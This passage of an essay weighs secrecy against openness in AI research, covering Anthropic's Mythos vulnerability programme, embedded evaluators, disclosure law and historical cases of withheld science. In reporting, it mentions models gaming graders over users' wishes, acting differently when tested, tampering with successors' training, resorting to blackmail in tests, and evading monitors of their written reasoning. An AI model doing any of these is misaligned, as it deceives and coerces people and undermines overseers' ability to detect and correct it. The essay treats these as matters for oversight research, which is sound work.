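In April 2026 Anthropic tried to apply coordinated disclosure to a whole model. It believed that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that other developers would soon have similar models. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it extended access to about 150 more organisations.

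Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. For each flaw without a patch, Anthropic published only a hash, a short string calculated from a description of the flaw. Nobody can recover the description from the hash, but anyone can check that the two match once Anthropic reveals the description.

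Claude Mythos's ability to attack software seems to be real, with some caveats. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports a test on 50 known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, with five attempts at each. Mythos produced a working attack in 181 of the 250 attempts, compared with two for Anthropic's previous model. Anthropic designed and ran the test, and switched off protections that a real attacker would have to get past.

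Finding flaws was much easier than fixing them. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and use. The maintainers had patched 75 of them. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that own their code did better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model.

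By October, Anthropic's partners had reported finding at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic had found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The partners' figure comes from a survey and counts flaws found. The number repaired may be far lower.

In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record of its open-source scanning on 2 November. Only 217, or 0.57 per cent, were marked as fixed. The total includes suspected flaws that nobody had checked, but 217 is still only about 4 per cent of the 5,500 verified findings. In the previous eight weeks, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

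VulnCheck also interpreted an increase in "duplicates" from 2 to 1,670 as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of another of Anthropic's own findings, so the increase is not evidence of rediscovery.

Some experts doubt that Mythos was unusually capable. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denied that it was better than other models at finding flaws and complained that Anthropic was asking for trust without giving details. However, Anthropic reports that the UK's AISI found Mythos to be the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated multistep attacks, which is some independent evidence that it was unusually capable.

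It is too early to tell whether defenders gained from getting access first. VulnCheck knew of attackers using only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credited to Anthropic, perhaps because owners fixed the rest in time or because attackers had no use for them. Unauthorised users also gained access to the model, which weakened the defenders' head start. If open models stayed 4 to 7 months behind on hacking, as AISI estimated in July, anyone with the hardware could have had a model like Mythos Preview between August and November, when most of the flaws in Anthropic's record were not marked as fixed.

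Anthropic has since tried giving defenders less access to the model. In August it began running a successor, Mythos 5, on customers' code and giving them the results without direct access to the model. In October it replaced Glasswing with three levels of vetted access, reserving the least restricted level for organisations that test systems such as power grids. It did this without publishing how it trained the models. The maintainers needed accurate reports and more people to write patches, and a paper on Anthropic's training methods would not have provided either.

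## What secrecy costs safety research and public oversight

The third premise is that the time gained by withholding research outweighs the harm done by secrecy. Safety researchers outside the companies may lose some of that time because they can't study unpublished work, and governments may not know what to prepare for. But much of the harm that critics attribute to secrecy comes from companies hiding finished models, test results and accidents, while a closed publication norm covers only capability insights.

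### Unreleased models

Outsiders usually get a model months after its developer does. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, AI Frontiers, 2025) gives the example of an OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad months before the company expected to release it. By the time academics can test such a model, its developer may be working on the next one.

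Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests just before release come too late. The paper says the problem behind the July break-in at Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so these tests could not have caught it. A model can do harm while only its developer's staff are using it, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

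Outsiders can study open-weight models, including the weights themselves, and Epoch AI put these models about four months behind the best closed ones. That is enough for much general research on how models work, but it can't show whether a particular company's newest system is safe. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), joint work with OpenAI found that as reinforcement learning went on, models could increasingly favour what their grader would reward over what users had asked for. Someone with only the finished model would find it hard to see that change.

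A developer could solve much of this by letting outsiders test unreleased models without publishing how it trained them. Keeping the training methods secret still delays outside research, though. For example, outsiders could prompt o1-preview but had to guess at much of its training until DeepSeek published a recipe they could run and study.

A small calculation shows how much delay the third premise can tolerate. Suppose dangerous systems would arrive in *T* months without secrecy. Secrecy adds *D* months but slows safety research by a fraction *c*. Researchers then complete (*T* + *D*)(1 − *c*) months' worth of work instead of *T*, so they come out ahead only if

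*c* < *D* / (*T* + *D*).

In the invented starting case used earlier for exclusivity, withholding delayed rivals by 4.9 months for a tenfold insight and 1.6 months for a 1.5-fold one. If *T* is 24 months, that gain disappears once safety research slows by 17 per cent for the larger insight or 6 per cent for the smaller. Company safety teams can still use the secret methods, so most of the slowdown falls on outsiders. If outsiders do half of all safety research, their pace could fall by about a third for the larger insight, or an eighth for the smaller, before secrecy did more harm than good.

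Nobody has measured *c*. It is probably tiny for a minor efficiency gain, which few safety researchers need to know about, and much larger for a new way of training models to reason. The calculation also assumes that the discoverer doesn't build the dangerous system itself. If it did, *D* would be zero.

### Safety findings that stay inside

Companies also withhold safety research. DeepMind reportedly withheld unflattering results, and Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that much of OpenAI's safety work was unpublished.

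In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) counted 9,439 papers on generative AI published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 1,178 concerned safety or reliability. Public output seemed to fall between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. Only 4 per cent of company papers dealt with areas the team considered high-risk in everyday use, such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation. After dividing credit for joint papers, the team counted eight papers on misinformation from companies and 53 from universities.

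A count of published papers can't show how many others a company suppressed. Strauss and colleagues note that DeepMind was also turning from pure research to building products, which could reduce its output without any rule against publishing. The universities had no such products to protect, yet only 6 per cent of their papers covered the high-risk areas. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also each published safety research that received far more citations than any of the universities' did.

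The team's stronger evidence is that companies have records of how people use their models, reports of failures, and internal test results that outsiders can't get. Most of this information would not teach a rival how to train a better model.

Many safety results stay private because writing a paper takes time and some results are too minor to justify it. Others would help attackers, such as a reliable way around a model's safeguards. But a company may also want to keep private a technique that makes its product more dependable, or avoid the lawsuits and bad press that can follow an admission of failure. Anthropic attracted hostile coverage when it reported that Claude had resorted to blackmail in tests. It later found deception and even blackmail in all 16 leading models it tested, as AI Frontiers notes. A company that had never run or published such tests would have avoided the initial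 hostile coverage.

Makers of self-driving cars have a similar incentive. Sandhaus and colleagues found in 2025 that the companies were reluctant to share crash data, partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

When an AI company keeps a safety method secret, other teams repeat the work or build strong models without it. This is especially harmful if the danger is loss of control, because a well-meaning rival might cause a disaster that the method would have prevented. Methods that could also make models more capable are harder to share. MIRI worried that its alignment theory could do this, and scalable oversight, the use of AI to help people supervise stronger AI, is another example.

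### What the public and the state can't see

Delaney and Acharya accept private testing before release, but they worry that companies will keep their best models inside for longer as the models get better at research, since selling access would give competitors the same help. By August 2025 Google was generating over a quarter of its new code with AI, and its engineers had a coding assistant that nobody outside the company could use.

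The essay's prediction that some important systems may never be released is based mostly on this incentive. Mythos only partly fits the prediction, because Anthropic restricted access to the model but told the public what it could do.

Delaney and Acharya want better protection against theft, so their essay does not support general openness. They would require companies to tell the US government about their most capable internal models, including how they use and secure them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, would also examine models earlier in development. Their plan would give the government information that should still be kept from rival companies and foreign spies.

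A government also needs to know about accidents. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control," according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested the claim. A company can report such incidents without explaining how it trains its models.

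### Kokotajlo's argument against secret AGI

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2025 that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical. He had previously thought openness was the greater danger, because it would intensify the race.

1. A company could well train AGI before the end of the decade.
2. By default, only its leaders and a few teams would know about the system for some months.
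3. They would use it to automate their research and build stronger systems. Fear of a public backlash, and of rivals trying harder to catch up, would tempt them to stay quiet for longer.
4. A few dozen people would therefore have to judge whether the AI was trustworthy, and an even smaller group would decide which of their warnings to take seriously.
5. So small a group would be likely to miss or dismiss a serious problem, and people could lose control of the AI.
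6. If they did keep control, the same small group would have enormous power and nobody outside could check it.

The first premise is a forecast, but the rest of the argument would still apply if AGI arrived later. Delaney and Acharya describe much the same incentives as the second and third premises. Strong security makes the fourth premise more likely to be true. At RAND's ISL5, Dr Chen does not know who works on the training team, so she could hardly notice what its members had overlooked.

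The fifth premise is more open to dispute. In Bostrom's account of the race, a developer with a long lead might take more care, but outsiders who don't know the system exists can't tell whether the developer will.

Publishing training methods would do little about the concentration of power described in the sixth premise, since it might only spread power from one company to the few with enough chips. Kokotajlo's argument is much stronger against hiding a system's existence, abilities and goals than against hiding how to build it.

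### Secret methods and public risk reports

Supporters of closed publication can therefore propose that companies keep their methods secret but report abilities, risks and incidents. These reports would shorten the time a company has a new ability to itself, because rivals would learn what is possible. A company could reduce this effect by reporting only after it had tested the model and by leaving out which technique produced the improvement.

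Outsiders also need to be able to check what the company reports. The evidence they need depends on which claim they are checking, as proposals from Apollo Research and from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, show. The last column of the table below is a rough judgement.

| Safety claim | What an outsider needs to check it | How much of the training method this reveals |
|---|---|---|
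| The model cannot help much with making a weapon | The model without its safeguards, and expert testers | Very little |
| Monitoring would catch misbehaviour inside the company | Logs, internal rules and interviews with staff | Little, but a lot about the business |
| An incident was an isolated failure | Transcripts, interviews and the conditions of training | Some |
| The model's written reasoning would reveal a plan to evade control | The raw reasoning, and how training rewarded it | Some |
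| Training did not encourage the model to evade control | Copies saved at several stages, training data and records of rewards | A great deal |

A public report may be enough for the first claim if other testers can use the model. The last requires somebody outside the company to see at least part of the method. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a person familiar with the companies' dealings with evaluators told Reuters that this overlap between intellectual property and evidence of risk leads to disputes and redactions.

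Checking also takes time. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit got six days on site at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

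### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025 as SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and a report whenever they release a new frontier model. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models internally. The act protects employees who report such risks.

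Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. They also keep documentation on the model's design, training and data, which the office can request. The public gets much less, since signatories publish summaries where needed to deal with large-scale risks and can remove sensitive commercial information from them.

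OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to meet the baseline requirements of both the California and European rules. Neither makes a company publish its training methods. California relies heavily on the company's own account, while the European regulator can ask for some of the technical information behind it.

### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access" too. Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to use independent auditors or evaluators.

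Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, published on 22 September, included time to fix problems before publication.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four research groups as assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in detail. Three of the agreements compare as follows.

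| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and approved staff | A handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected tests |
| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI can withhold material over security, feasibility or intellectual property | OpenAI decides on requests for more |
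| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing on internal-only models |

METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closest to the September promises. It mainly leaves out the model's architecture, or design, which is a capability insight in the strict sense. This omission could matter if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning in numbers that people can't read. A monitor that reads written reasoning would then miss more, and METR might have to discover this from the model's behaviour.

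OpenAI's agreements are narrower. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like." It will examine at least one internal-only model, but the public will see results only for released models. The board committee that oversees OpenAI's safety will get the full report. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a smaller scope than it had proposed.

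Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors but said it did not meet Altman's commitment. Mother Jones was harsher, and disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

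Employees may also be afraid to talk. OpenAI dismissed three that autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

Money can also compromise an evaluator. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. But Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it while the two companies run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had published an open letter opposing this kind of commercial tie.

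OpenAI announced its pilots only in November, so it is too soon to judge them by their findings. But the agreements show that developers can let outsiders see some training data and unreleased models without publishing them.

### Telling a safety reason from a commercial one

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to the company's safety work. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information." Both reasons can apply to the same document, so a company can cite only the one that sounds better.

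A single refusal to publish seldom reveals a company's motive, but a pattern in what it publishes and withholds can. A finding that its own chatbot gives poor medical advice would hurt sales and be useless to most attackers. A way to get past the safeguards on everybody's models might make an impressive paper and help criminals. A company that withholds findings like the first and publishes findings like the second is probably protecting its business.

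The timing of a release is also evidence of why a company withheld a finding. A company concerned about misuse should release the finding when defenders are ready or the danger has passed. A fixed delay, such as DeepMind's reported embargo, suits a commercial motive better because it ends whether or not anyone has dealt with the danger.

Redactions could provide the most systematic evidence. SB 53 makes developers keep the unredacted originals, so California could compare a sample of the removed passages with the reasons developers give. Transluce plans to report which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined and how those decisions affected Transluce's conclusions. If OpenAI mostly refused to share training recipes, that would fit either motive, but refusing to share records of failures that contain no recipe would be much harder to justify on safety grounds.

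## Whether a research community can hold to withholding

A company can withhold a finding for any reason, but a norm of withholding works only if every group with the same finding keeps quiet. The fourth premise assumes that researchers can do this. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why it is difficult even when everyone means well.

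### One publisher is enough

Suppose ten groups have each found a training method that would do more harm than good if it became public. Each group wants what is best for everyone and will publish only if it thinks the benefits are greater than the harm. Each has an independent 10 per cent chance of getting this wrong. All ten hold back with probability 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, so the method comes out with probability

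1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65.

When any one of several parties can act alone, the act happens more often than their pooled judgement would support. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. If *N* groups each have an independent chance *p* of wrongly deciding to publish, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

| Groups with the finding | Each errs 10% of the time | Each errs 1% of the time |
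|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% |
| 50 | 99% | 39% |

In the full model, *p* depends on how harmful publication would be. Each group's estimate is the true value plus a random error, and a group publishes by mistake when the error is large enough to make harmful publication look beneficial. If the harm equals one standard deviation of the error, a single group publishes by mistake 16 per cent of the time, and with four groups the chance that at least one publishes is about half. Groups rarely misjudge extremely harmful findings, so the curse matters most for moderately harmful ones.

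AI researchers read the same papers and hear the same arguments, so they will often make the same mistakes, which lowers the risk that at least one group publishes. If all ten groups always reached the same verdict, that risk would fall to 10 per cent. But *N* also includes everyone who could work the finding out, whether or not they have agreed to keep quiet. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had kept it secret. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it, because they believed secrecy was shielding nuclear policy from public scrutiny.

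The model leaves out self-interest, which usually pushes companies towards secrecy and academics towards publishing. But companies sometimes publish too, as DeepSeek did with its paper on reasoning models.

### Deferring to other people's judgement

The groups could share their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. That would correct some mistakes, but people often still disagree after a full discussion. Groups with secret findings may also not know whom to consult, and consulting can spread the information they want to contain.

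A group that can't consult anyone can still allow for the curse. A sensible bidder at an auction bids less because the highest bidder has probably overestimated the prize. Similarly, a group should ask what publication would be worth if every other group had considered it and decided against it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious to be when the true values and the errors in estimating them both have a standard deviation of 1. If two groups have the finding, each should publish only if it estimates the value at more than 0.54. If four groups have it, the threshold rises to 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an online essay, argues that people who allow for their own fallibility largely escape the problem. Bostrom and colleagues accept this for ideally rational agents but doubt that real people can do the calculation.

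Another remedy is to let the group decide while its members keep their own views. They can follow an existing law or custom, hold a majority vote, or publish only if they expect a majority to agree. In a vote among the ten groups, at least six would have to make the same mistake for the vote to go wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance of that would be about one in 7,000.

A majority can also silence a dissenter who is right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks have often brought about what people now regard as progress. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on that concession to argue that acting alone usually does good. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember mavericks' successes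 better than their failures, and that a vote that included the wider public might have backed Ellsberg.

For AI, much depends on what the dissenter wants to reveal. An employee who exposes a dangerous hidden model resembles Ellsberg, but a closed publication norm doesn't cover such disclosures. A researcher wrongly stopped from publishing a training method loses time and credit, but can still argue for its release.

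In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) argues that institutions often limit the damage from the curse. A chemist can put forward a promising malaria drug without settling every doubt about side effects, because later trials will look for them. He advises more caution where such checks are missing, as with rare disasters, weakly regulated fields and new technologies, and he considers future AI an example of all three.

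### Nuclear fission, 1939–1940

In 1935, years before there was a discovery to hide, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard proposed that physicists share dangerous nuclear results only with colleagues in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that leading British physicists thought his idea for a chain reaction was unworkable and found scientific secrecy alien.

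In January 1939 Szilard learned that uranium atoms could be split. If each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms, a chain reaction might power a bomb. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work secret, and Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, promising to cable if the Americans agreed on any restrictions. Joliot's team heard nothing for weeks, assumed the idea had been dropped, and published evidence that fission did release neutrons.

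The Columbia group had found the same thing. After Germany invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia that March, Szilard and Edward Teller pressed Fermi again. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to abide by the majority and asked *Physical Review* to delay the papers. He followed the group without changing his mind, as Bostrom and colleagues would later recommend.

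Szilard's circle then proposed a wider pact. Physicists would still submit papers to journals, so that nobody lost credit, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists supported the plan, Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts, and a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate.

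Joliot refused to join the pact. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and he feared that if others broke the pact, his team would lose credit and, with it, money for nuclear power research. He also doubted that privately circulated papers would stay out of Germany. A news release had wrongly reported that the Washington group had already found the important neutrons, which made the secret seem lost. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American history, instead attributes his refusal to a letter in *Physical Review* submitted before all the Americans had joined.

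Only the French and Columbia groups were doing this kind of experiment, but the French and Fermi both believed that scientists everywhere were working on the problem. Researchers who say that somebody else will soon publish may be overestimating their competition just as badly.

Columbia then released its papers. In April Joliot's team estimated that each fission released between three and four neutrons, which persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research followed.

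The Americans tried again in 1940, one paper at a time. In February the editor of *Physical Review* agreed to hold Szilard's article on a uranium-carbon reactor until Szilard released it (Tate, 1940). That spring Fermi reluctantly kept secret a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so suited a reactor. German scientists later got this wrong and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they could never get enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

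In June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium because they had not seen its connection with fission. A norm can fail this way even when nobody wants to break it. Protests, some from as far away as Britain, helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, win support for a voluntary system. Journal editors sent him possibly sensitive papers, and a committee of scientists decided which to hold back. Breit promised to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit.

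Smyth calls the arrangement "very successful," but adds that physicists soon had few papers to submit because most had joined the war effort. TIME reported during the war that *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one. In 1946, according to APS News (2024), the US Army sought the release of wartime research that no longer needed protection.

MIRI's *New report* (2015) judges Szilard's efforts a partial success, since he got many sensitive results withheld and seems to have encouraged others to do the same. By the time Breit's committee started work, German troops were defeating France, and even reluctant physicists accepted that the danger was real. The committee also had an easier job than Szilard, since it needed cooperation only from American journals. It did not keep the secret from the Soviet Union, which noticed the missing papers and had spies inside the later bomb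 project.

### Cryptography, 1977–1981

American cryptographers came under pressure to withhold their research in peacetime. In 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) that discussing cryptography at its meetings could break arms export law. The IEEE went ahead with its symposium. According to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers for them, so that the universities would provide legal backing. The government took no action. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied that the agency had tried to suppress the research and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

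Martin Hellman, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, tried not to interfere with the NSA's work. He asked its staff which subjects to avoid, but they refused to tell him. A list of forbidden subjects would itself have risked drawing attention to them.

The government had more power over patents, because the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 let it forbid inventors to disclose what was in their applications. In 1978 it issued such an order to George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee who had invented an encryption device. It issued another to a group led by Carl Nicolai, who had designed a scrambler for voice radio. Reason's *Data Privacy* says that the Army's reviewer had advised against secrecy in Nicolai's case, and that the NSA was responsible for the order. Nicolai's group took the story to the journal *Science*. The government withdrew both orders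 within months, and the publicity probably brought the inventions more attention than the patents would have.

In 1981 the NSA, the National Science Foundation and the American Council on Education arrived at a voluntary system. Researchers could send papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency could request changes but not require them. Davida, who served on the study group that proposed the system, wrote a dissent. Inman later warned scientists that if they rejected voluntary censorship, they would probably face stricter legal rules.

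By then the central ideas of public-key cryptography had been in print for four or five years. GCHQ had kept the same ideas secret among a small staff, but the academics had strong reasons to publish, and a voluntary review system was unlikely to stop them.

### Bird flu, 2011–2012

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but has killed about half of those known to have caught it. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each produced a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. That December a US biosecurity advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the teams' conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work.

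The journals held the papers while officials looked for a way to give the full versions to scientists who needed them, but the officials found no workable system. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting, attended mostly by flu specialists, favoured full publication. The US board reversed its advice in March after reading revised papers, voting unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's. Both papers were out in full by the end of June.

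This attempt at withholding failed without anyone needing to defy it, because Fouchier had already described his results at a conference and his paper's reviewers knew them too. The flu researchers had more success with a pause on new experiments of this kind, which they announced for 60 days and kept up for about a year. In 1974, American microbiologists had similarly suspended some genetic engineering until a conference could agree on safety guidelines. Researchers may find it easier to put off an experiment than to hide its results, because until they run it there are no results to leak.

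Armstrong criticises how flu researchers defended such work. They relied on internal reviews and reviewers with similar priorities. He thinks these checks suit ordinary laboratory risks but may fail for rare catastrophes.

### Universities and AI

*Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (National Academies, 1996) describes how, after the cryptography dispute and similar conflicts, the National Academy of Sciences concluded in 1982 that "security through secrecy" would discourage research and ultimately weaken American technology. Three years later, President Ronald Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), under which the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible." Fundamental research means basic and applied science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, which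 excludes a company's proprietary work. If national security requires controlling federally funded research of this kind, the government is supposed to classify it.

NSDD-189 limits what the government does, so professors can still keep their own results private. But American export rules give universities a reason to keep their research open. Research that a university intends to publish is generally exempt, so foreign students can work on it without a licence. A laboratory that agreed to keep certain AI methods secret could lose the exemption for those methods, and might then need a licence to discuss them with some of its foreign students.

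Academics also need publications to get jobs and grants. Szilard saw this problem in 1939 and suggested compensating physicists who were not yet established for papers they withheld. In 1940 he persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back his doctoral thesis, which was already in proof. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) argues that pressure to publish distracts researchers from asking why a project is worth doing. It found AI's publication norms fragmented and even contradictory, so a student who withheld a finding could not count on others doing the same.

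Doctoral students also leave within a few years, often for companies, and take what they know with them. A university has less control over them than a company has over staff who have signed confidentiality agreements. AI has no equivalent of *Physical Review*, whose editor saw nearly all the important American physics papers before they appeared. An AI researcher can post a paper as a preprint, before peer review, as soon as it is finished. Thousands of people may have read it by the time a conference reviewer raises a concern.

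Many researchers support some caution. In the survey reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 59 per cent agreed that research institutions should practise prepublication review, a check for possible harm before a paper's release. Only 20 per cent agreed strongly. The survey went out in autumn 2019 to 3,030 researchers with papers at two leading conferences, and 524 answered at least part of it. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities.

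In the survey, review meant a serious discussion of the ethics of publishing, which is a much smaller commitment than keeping a finding secret. Respondents were most willing to withhold the trained model, which only 22 per cent said researchers must share every time. They were least willing to withhold a high-level description of the methods, which 84 per cent said must always be shared, although this is the part that gives away an idea hazard. The answers date from three years before ChatGPT, and views may have changed a good deal since.

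### Unpublished ideas in chatbots

In September 2026 two academics complained that AI companies had announced discoveries close to their own unpublished work, which they had shared with the companies' models. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who worked at Anthropic but did this research as a personal project, had spent about a year on the equations that describe fluid flow. On 7 September they announced a result for fluids without friction. The next day OpenAI announced a solution to the harder Navier–Stokes problem, which includes friction and carries a $1 million prize. *The Million-Dollar Question of AI-Driven Research* (Im, 2026) reports that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents in parallel. Buckmaster and Alpöge had used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and Buckmaster asked whether their work had influenced the company's.

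OpenAI denied it. Exame's *A IA pode superar a ciência?* (2026) reports that an internal investigation ruled out any influence from what Buckmaster had typed in the previous two months, including through training. The company also said that neither its researchers nor its agents had access to the pair's work before it became public. As Exame reports it, the denial about training covers only two months of a project that lasted about a year.

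Two weeks later, Anthropic said that its Claude agents had discovered a new enzyme system. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had shared key findings with Claude. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication on the system, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts," and that its molecular biology team could not see those transcripts, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

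In elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, Mestre said that Claude had access to his thesis manuscript, his laboratory's shared folders and his emails with collaborators, but that he had no proof it had used them. He thought it more likely that Anthropic's scientists already knew of the enzymes and had steered the model towards them. Neither complaint establishes that an idea leaked, because two groups can reach the same result independently. Only the companies have the records that would show whether that happened here.

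Even if both denials are true, researchers who agree to withhold their work may still disclose it to developers through chatbots. Suppose an academic keeps a training method private so that frontier developers won't use it, then asks a developer's chatbot to debug the code. The method is now on that developer's computers, and the academic has to trust the company's rules about who can see it. Help Net Security's *AI prompt confidentiality and false citations worry researchers* (2026) describes a study that watched 15 researchers use AI tools for reading and generating ideas. They routinely entered draft research questions and unpublished work, and only two raised direct concerns about confidentiality.

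Academics have little legal protection. Im explains that copyright doesn't protect ideas or methods, and that a researcher who gives a secret to a chatbot may have forfeited trade-secret protection. Companies' terms of service may also let them keep what users type. Mestre decided to stop using Claude and move his work to open-source models, which a laboratory can run on its own computers. Exame reports that other scientists have also started to restrict what they share.

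The scientists' caution might keep some capability insights from companies, but they are mainly protecting their claim to a discovery and still intend to publish. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Resolution, told Exame that AI agents may solve the problems before scientists do, without needing anyone's notes. Academics who expect that have a reason to publish sooner, as Joliot did when he thought the Americans were about to beat him.

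## Procedures for deciding what to withhold

Even if a research community agreed to withhold dangerous findings, it would still have to recognise them, which is the second half of the fourth premise. This is hard because an important method can look minor in a small experiment. Researchers, companies and conferences have used or proposed several procedures for deciding what to withhold.

| Procedure | Who decides | What they must know | How it fails |
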